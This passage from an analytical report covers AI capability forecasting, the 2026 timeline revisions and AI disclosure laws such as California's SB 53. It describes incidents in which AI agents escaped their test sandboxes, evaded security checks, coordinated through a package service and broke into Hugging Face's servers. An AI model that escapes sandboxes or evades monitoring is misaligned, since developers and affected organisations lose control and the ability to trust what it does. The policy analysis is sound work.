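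Experts thus made opposite errors about the same generation of models. They expected the test score later than it came, and they overestimated how much practical help the models would give. A developer who strengthens safeguards when a model reaches the score may be years early, which costs money and annoys legitimate biologists. A developer who waits for evidence of practical help has to run an eight-week trial, and the models are out of date by the time it ends. The companies released two newer models before this trial had finished.

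### Forecasts that were too high

Developers of driverless cars have often overestimated their own systems. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence four and a half years later. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none. If "for sure" means 100%, his forecast has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Musk also had a commercial incentive to be optimistic, because Tesla was selling the cars. A few good demonstrations had made the remaining work look much smaller than it was, though driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

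Experts have overestimated how much AI speeds up programming. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterward, they still thought AI had cut their time by about 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

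METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part before now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. By then many programmers were refusing to do some of their work without AI. The study missed those tasks, where AI probably helped most, so METR thought the true gain was likely to be larger. The first result was probably right for its time, but using it to dismiss AI's effect on programming in 2026 would have been a mistake.

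Some people also expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen good arguments that by August models might manage software tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50% success rate. Progress was somewhat faster than before, with the length of task that models could manage doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but there was no big jump. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which the group later revised to about 75%.

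### The revisions of 2026

In 2026 the same group had to revise its forecasts three times, each time towards faster progress.

| Month | Change in the forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Coding agents were managing longer tasks sooner than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| August | Slightly earlier | New estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers |
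| November | All of the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher has to meet a similar test for research staff. The milestones are different, so the April and November dates can't be compared directly. But before November, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

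Well-calibrated forecasters should find it hard to guess the direction of their next revision. If they expect to move the date forward in three months, they already have a reason to move it now. Three moves in the same direction aren't strong evidence that the group is poorly calibrated, since three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight. The size of the last surprise is stronger evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident in their forecasts than before. Less than three months later, they saw a result that had a probability of under 4% in their most aggressive model.

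The result came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74). But METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the low end, with the same 80% share, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2, which would hardly have been a surprise. Until someone narrows the range, we can't tell how badly the August forecast failed.

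Others changed their minds in the same month. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realised or expected. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as sceptics predicted, which fits the laboratory trial rather well. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave its rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason.

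Much of the apparent agreement among that month's many revisions rests on one METR report about one company. What METR saw also has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread started by a pseudonymous writer in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled about a year later. Anthropic may have just made the same change later, in which case the doubling would not be the start of a continuing acceleration.

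Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long expected slow progress, was less convinced. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Even Erdil's forecast leaves about a one in five chance of an outcome that most safeguards now in use were not designed for. A company that needs two years to build a new kind of safeguard would have to start before knowing which forecast is right.

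### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on any benchmark. Before a model learns to chat or reason, developers train it to predict text. Its loss is its average surprise at the words (strictly, tokens) that actually come next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. OpenAI gave the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

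Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, went from improving by about 2% a year to improving by about 14%. A forecaster who had extended the old line in January 2026 would have badly underestimated the improvement by the summer.

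The reason for the break matters more for forecasting than its size. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break may reflect a backlog of research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its president described a model finished in about March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its old ideas, and people who extend the new line will overestimate future models. If AI is instead now doing much of the research, the curve could stay steep or get steeper. The next few models should help show which explanation is right.

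A lower loss also doesn't reveal which abilities have improved, and capability can rise a lot while loss barely changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Nearly all of that gain came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, the model that matched the virologists. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149.

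The opposite puzzle has since appeared. OpenAI's loss shows a break, but two capability indices show no matching one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that some models gain more than others from writing longer answers, which could hide the break. METR describes the idea as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, on the general difficulty of prediction: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

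### Whether developers judge their own systems better

Developers know more. OpenAI could watch its loss fall for about nine months before it published the figures, and Anthropic released its own curve only in December. Anthropic's chief science officer says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models that used thousands of times less computing. It also said that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict, and those are usually the ones that safeguards depend on.

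More knowledge doesn't always produce better forecasts. The programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed even after doing the work, and the scientists who planned the laboratory trial expected far more successes than outside superforecasters did. But on the tournament's AI questions, specialists forecast more accurately than generalists. None of these cases involves a company predicting what its own next model will be able to do.

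A nuclear test in 1954 shows how people with the best information available can all be wrong together. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. It reached 15, two and a half times the prediction. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would help the reaction. They thought the rest, lithium-7, would do practically nothing, but the fast neutrons in the explosion broke it apart and produced tritium, another fusion fuel.

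The designers' margin for error covered only what they were unsure about, so it left out lithium-7, whose behavior they thought they understood. Asking more designers would probably have produced more estimates near 6 megatons, because they shared that assumption. Asking more AI developers might not help either if they all assume that a model can't do something nobody trained it to do, or that agents in separate sandboxes can't work together.

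Radioactive ash from Castle Bravo fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of the crew died. Underestimating the bomb's yield was only part of the cause, because the wind also carried the ash in a direction the planners hadn't expected, and even a 6-megaton explosion at ground level would have produced a great deal of ash. The United States greatly enlarged the danger zone for later tests. Like the accident at OpenAI in July 2026, this one happened during a test that people were running partly to find out how powerful a technology was.

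The analogy is limited because physicists could measure how lithium-7 behaves and correct their calculations for every later bomb, while AI developers have no comparable theory of which abilities a given amount of training will produce. Fixing one wrong assumption may therefore not help much with the next model.

No major developer seems to have published a series of dated probabilities for what its next models would be able to do, followed by the results. Companies do make public predictions, but rarely in a form that anyone can score. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica. This prediction can't be scored as wrong if the breakthroughs don't come, because it is only a claim that they could.

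Such a record would be easy to keep. Before training a model, staff could write down the chance of each of 40 possible results, such as breaking into a particular test network, and publish the list after release. If they gave every result a 10% chance, about four should happen. If ten happened, and the results were independent, that would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number and good evidence that the company underestimates its models. The results wouldn't be fully independent, for the same reason that the four surprises in the 2022 tournament weren't, so confirming the bias would take records from several models. Outsiders could answer the same questions at the same time, which would finally allow a direct comparison of the two groups' forecasts.

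## Laws that require developers to disclose capabilities

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to report how they look for dangerous abilities and what they found. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws could expose some underestimates, although they rely mostly on what the developer itself has noticed. No law requires developers to publish dated forecasts of what their next models will be able to do.

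### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, and what protections they then apply. By the time they release a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part.

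The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

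SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described in July 2025, would have made companies publish their internal assessments, which no major developer was doing at the time.

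New York's RAISE Act originally took a different approach from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word, but it requires faster incident reports, sets higher fines for repeat violations and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

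The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Unlike either state law, the chapter also sets a standard for elicitation, under which testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could.

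| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Results of risk tests | Public summary by the time of release | Same as California | Report to the AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Internal-only models | Confidential summaries, usually every three months | Same as California | Probably outside the reporting duties |
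| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a tougher California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. For a model that cost $500 million in computing, that fine could have reached $50 million.

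### Attempts to override the states

These state laws may not last. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Trump issued an executive order to limit state AI rules shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

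Congress could override state AI laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would. The House draft of June 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could still follow.

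California may also change which models and developers SB 53 covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of both.

### Disclosing what nobody knows

The main objection to all these laws is that a developer can disclose only what it knows, and a developer that underestimates its model is wrong about what it has to report. If OpenAI had described its hacking tests in early July 2026, it could have reassured readers by writing, in good faith, that each agent ran in its own sandbox and that it had tested the sandbox.

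SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A reasonable, good-faith underestimate therefore doesn't violate this prohibition. That seems right, since fining companies for honest mistakes would encourage them to write vaguely, but it means the law has to correct such underestimates indirectly.

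The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models. California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to describe how it assesses its models and then follow that description, so a company that commits to little testing is required to do little. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 also dropped requirements to disclose testing. Developers must report "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but a company that makes no assessment has nothing to report, although its framework must still explain how it manages that risk.

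A duty to disclose without a duty to test can even reduce testing. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 2012 that companies may look harder for dangers in their products if they can keep quiet about what they find. Suppose that a test costs c and has a probability p of finding a dangerous ability. Finding it saves the developer A by preventing accidents, but disclosing it costs D in delays and lost customers. A developer that can stay silent runs the test when

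pA > c

whereas one that must disclose runs it only when

p(A − D) > c

With invented figures of c = $2 million, p = 10%, A = $50 million and D = $40 million, a developer that can stay silent expects the test to save it $5 million, so it runs the test. A developer that must disclose expects to save only $1 million, which is less than the test's $2 million cost, so it skips the test. A fine for skipping would have to exceed $1 million to change that decision, and $1 million is the most California can impose for a violation. Polinsky and Shavell also found that the problem disappears if companies always have to pay for the harm their products cause, because they then gain nothing by staying silent.

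A detailed enough disclosure can also let outsiders spot what a developer has missed. For example, if a company reports that its model failed a task in all five attempts, readers can see that five attempts were too few to rule out an occasional success. They can't check anything if the company reports only that it found no significant risk. SB 53 requires summaries, and either kind of report could qualify as one.

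Even a bad report leaves some record of what the developer believed before an accident, which incident databases lack. A framework with written thresholds, followed by a dated summary of test results, is good evidence of that belief. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted version of a published document for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with what the model turned out to be able to do. The reports on internal use would be even more useful, but they are confidential, so they don't help independent researchers.

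SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which suits the problem because people at a developer know different things. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report, and must share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. New York's final law left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

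News of an unexpected capability can also help other developers. Anthropic would probably not have found its own test incidents in July 2026 if OpenAI hadn't announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But no disclosure law clearly required that announcement. A warning also doesn't always work. OpenAI still relied on its sandbox after Anthropic reported an escape in April.

### How the laws would have treated the accidents

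None of these laws applied to the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released in April 2025. SB 53 would have made little difference anyway, because flattery doesn't help anyone build a weapon and its harms accumulate over many separate conversations, not in a single incident. The European Code comes closer because it lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, though its description fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that agrees too much. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test to report on. A law requiring developers to list all their tests, whatever the risk, might have helped more, because Anthropic already had a sycophancy test and an outsider could have asked why OpenAI didn't.

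California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it covers internal-only models. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in is less clear. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of these:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
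- a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last, on deception, could apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The definition excludes tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so a regulator could argue that the break-in qualifies. OpenAI could reply that evading a security check isn't deception, or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially risen.

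If the definition did apply and the reporting periods began on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning the internal network and using a message board, California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, the day after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted the tests. Neither law would have let the state office that received the report stop the tests. The report would probably have helped more inside OpenAI, because anyone drafting it would have had to ask what else colleagues had seen. That might have brought together the observations that never reached the people in charge of the response on 5 July.

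The weak point in this argument is that someone on call must first recognise a reportable incident, and the staff on call that day advised that the run could continue. New York's wording is better because the reporting period also starts when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so the company can't extend the deadline by delaying a decision.

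In Europe, The Next Web argues that Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, applies only once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack, so the argument looks right for that model. However, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. If OpenAI offered that model in Europe, the AI Office might be able to demand a report on its small part in the attack, but not on the research model's role.

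Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that makes companies publish the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's explanation against the evidence. But traces can run to millions of words, and in a case like this one they would contain stolen passwords and working attacks.

The state laws would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report its test incidents, because the incidents injured nobody, did limited damage and didn't involve deceiving Anthropic. A report due within 15 days, or even 72 hours, would have given Anthropic's first explanation, which the company had revised by September. Both states allow a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but neither requires it to.

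### The testing exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Developers would have to report such incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

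The bill's definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It includes a system that conceals an ability from a monitor, sabotages a shutdown or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody gets hurt. But it counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says the Hugging Face break-in would therefore fall outside the law, and calls the exemption sensible because nobody wants to punish companies for testing their models.

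That is a good reason to exempt whatever a model does inside a test, but Hugging Face wasn't part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left their sandboxes. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase. The bill probably wasn't written with this case in mind, since the draft is dated 13 July, more than a week before anyone outside the two companies knew of OpenAI's involvement.

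The exemption would also treat similar behaviour differently depending on whether it happened during a test. The escapes by OpenAI's agents in May and September might count as incidents, because they happened in training, which isn't obviously a test. The July break-in did far more damage, but it started in a hacking test and might not count. Exempting only effects that stay inside the test environment would fix this without discouraging testing.

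### Evidence from developers' reports and other industries

Before these laws, developers' reports were uneven. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that companies were inconsistent about whether and when they published model cards and what they put in them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the drop may exaggerate the decline in disclosure. Much of the index also covers topics such as training data, which have little to do with underestimating a model.

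A law can easily fix late reports, as SB 53 now does for the models it covers, but making reports comparable is harder. For example, AISI's and Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra were hard to compare because the two had no shared definition of a hardened target. Neither state law prescribes common tests or terms. It is too early to measure SB 53's effect on the quality of reports, and California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

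Mandatory disclosure has changed behaviour in other industries. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal law made the larger ones mail their test results to customers. These suppliers' violations of drinking water rules fell by 30 to 44%. Hans Christensen and colleagues studied a 2010 American law that made mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. Official citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, even though the records were already on a government website. Managers apparently took the figures more seriously when they had to show them to investors.

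These results apply only partly to AI. Regulators had already told the water suppliers what to test for, and government inspectors wrote the mines' citations, so disclosure gave companies a reason to act on known problems. An AI developer that has underestimated its model has a problem it hasn't measured. The studies are therefore more relevant to a case like OpenAI's unheeded warnings of May and June than to one in which a developer missed an ability.

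Aviation has more experience spreading news of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes the names, warns the industry about hazards and publishes the reports in a database. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty. The scheme now collects around 100,000 reports a year. Nobody can say how many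 crashes it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

Like NASA's system, SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but it doesn't protect a company that reports its own mistake from penalties. It also covers only very serious events, whereas most of what NASA collects is minor. The yearly public summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so a developer could learn from it that there had been two cases of deception, but not that agents can use a package service as a message board, which is the detail it would need. More detail would make anonymity hard to keep, because so few companies are large enough for the law to cover.

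### What disclosure costs

The details that would let outsiders find a gap in a developer's testing can also help attackers. They could use a full account of elicitation to get the most out of a model, and a list of what it can break into to choose targets. For that reason, Anthropic withheld details of most of the flaws Mythos Preview found. Both state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could stretch them to cover almost anything interesting about a model's hacking ability. The developer has to explain its redactions, but only a regulator or a court could check the explanation.

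Much of the required paperwork is unrelated to whether developers underestimate their systems. SB 53's transparency report, for example, has to include the developer's website, a way to contact it and the languages the model supports. The risk summaries could also become routine, with lawyers reusing the previous year's wording. Companies that already publish system cards can use them to comply, so the law adds little to their costs or to what they disclose.

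Being candid also creates legal risk. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the break-in, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. The states would have had questions however OpenAI had behaved. But OpenAI's own report showed that staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and another company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to put such observations in writing. Disclosure would then fail to create the record of earlier beliefs that it is supposed to create.

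Supporters accept some of these drawbacks because the alternatives are also poor. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says California's approach builds evidence for future regulation. Gathering evidence is a better argument for disclosure than preventing accidents now, but the evidence will be limited if the most informative reports stay confidential.

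### Outside testing as a legal duty

If developers don't know what their models can do, a law could require someone else to test them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but these check whether a developer has complied with the state's AI safety law. The law, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require such audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the audits don't begin until 2028. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the model had an ability that none of those tests measured.

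Some proposals go beyond disclosure. A draft U.S. House bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A 2025 Senate bill would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. Signatories to the European Code are already expected to have independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

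A second tester is more useful the more its methods differ from the developer's. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If an outside tester also has a 30% chance of missing it, and its mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But if the outsider uses similar tasks and token limits, it might miss 80% of what the developer missed, which raises the chance to 24%. A law should therefore give outsiders the freedom and computing budget to design their own tests, and not just have them repeat the developer's.

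Outside testing might have caught some of the problems behind these accidents and missed others. An independent tester might well have run a sycophancy test on GPT-4o. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be sold, so a law that required testing only before release would not have covered it. A tester who ran its agents one at a time would also have seen little of what they could do as a group. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and, as far as anyone knows, judged its ability correctly, but the failure in Anthropic's tests came from the model's tendency to carry on.

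Outside testers can also cause accidents. The UK AI Security Institute's incident happened during its own exercise, and Irregular had built the environments in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. More compulsory testing would mean more runs with the filters off, on more organisations' computers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no security standards for test environments.

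## Treating a model as more capable than tests have shown

Disclosure laws and outside tests are meant to correct a developer's estimate of what its model can do. A developer can also allow for an estimate that is too low by choosing safeguards for the highest level of ability it can't rule out, even if it doesn't know the model's true ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this since 2025, first for biology and later for hacking.

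### How a margin works

In the simple model, an accident becomes possible when a system's true capability, C, exceeds the developer's belief, B, plus a margin, M. In practice, developers don't strengthen safeguards a little at a time. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised a stronger set of protections. If T is the threshold, a developer with a margin switches to the stronger set when

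B + M ≥ T

while a developer without one waits until B reaches T. Anthropic has a rule of this kind, which requires the stronger protections for any model that it has not shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. The rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because staff who want weaker safeguards have to show that the model is safe enough for them.

Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer that took "can't rule out" literally would have to guard every model against everything. The margin needs a size, and the right size depends on costs. Suppose that the stronger safeguards cost S, and that there is a probability p that the model is above the threshold despite its test results. If it is, weak safeguards would lead to expected damage of L, and the stronger ones would prevent a share r of that. The margin pays when

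p × r × L > S

Suppose a model that is more capable than tests have shown would cause $2 billion in losses, and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent 80% of them. If there is a 10% chance that the model is that capable, the safeguards are worth $160 million, which is more than they cost. If the chance is 1%, they are worth only $16 million, which is less than they cost. The break-even point is about 3%, so the developer only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that.

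That calculation includes everyone's losses. If the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, the safeguards would save it $32 million even when p is 10%, less than the safeguards cost. A margin can therefore benefit society overall but lose money for the company that pays for it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

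Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved too, but Anthropic judged that it was still well short of the threshold, and so applied the protections only to Opus 4, as a precaution.

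After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model this way before it knew whether the model would need the protection. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to learn from running them. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also added over 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. One of them limits how fast data can leave its computers, which hinders theft because the model's files are so large.

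Starting early had some value regardless of what Opus 4 could do. Before the launch, people Anthropic had invited to attack the classifiers found a few ways past them, and the company worked out fixes. The classifiers required some extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate users, though vetted organisations could get exemptions.

Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In the laboratory trial of summer 2025, AI gave beginners no clear advantage, which suggests that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had feared. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help.

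### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with even less direct evidence. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run commands on a computer. In its system card, OpenAI rated the agent "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability. One staff member said that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). The protections included refusing risky requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review.

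*ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without the High rating it gave the agent. The agent's tools may have justified the different treatment, but the similar scores suggest that the rating reflected added caution more than a higher estimate of the agent's capabilities.

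They also make later findings about o3 a fair guide to the agent, but the virology test and the laboratory trial gave conflicting results. OpenAI still kept the margin when it released GPT-5 in August, giving the version that reasons at length the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the rating of ChatGPT agent as a best practice. A cautious rating helps only if the safeguards it triggers are stronger, however, and AI Lab Watch was more critical of those. It argued that OpenAI's standard for securing a High model was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

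### Astra

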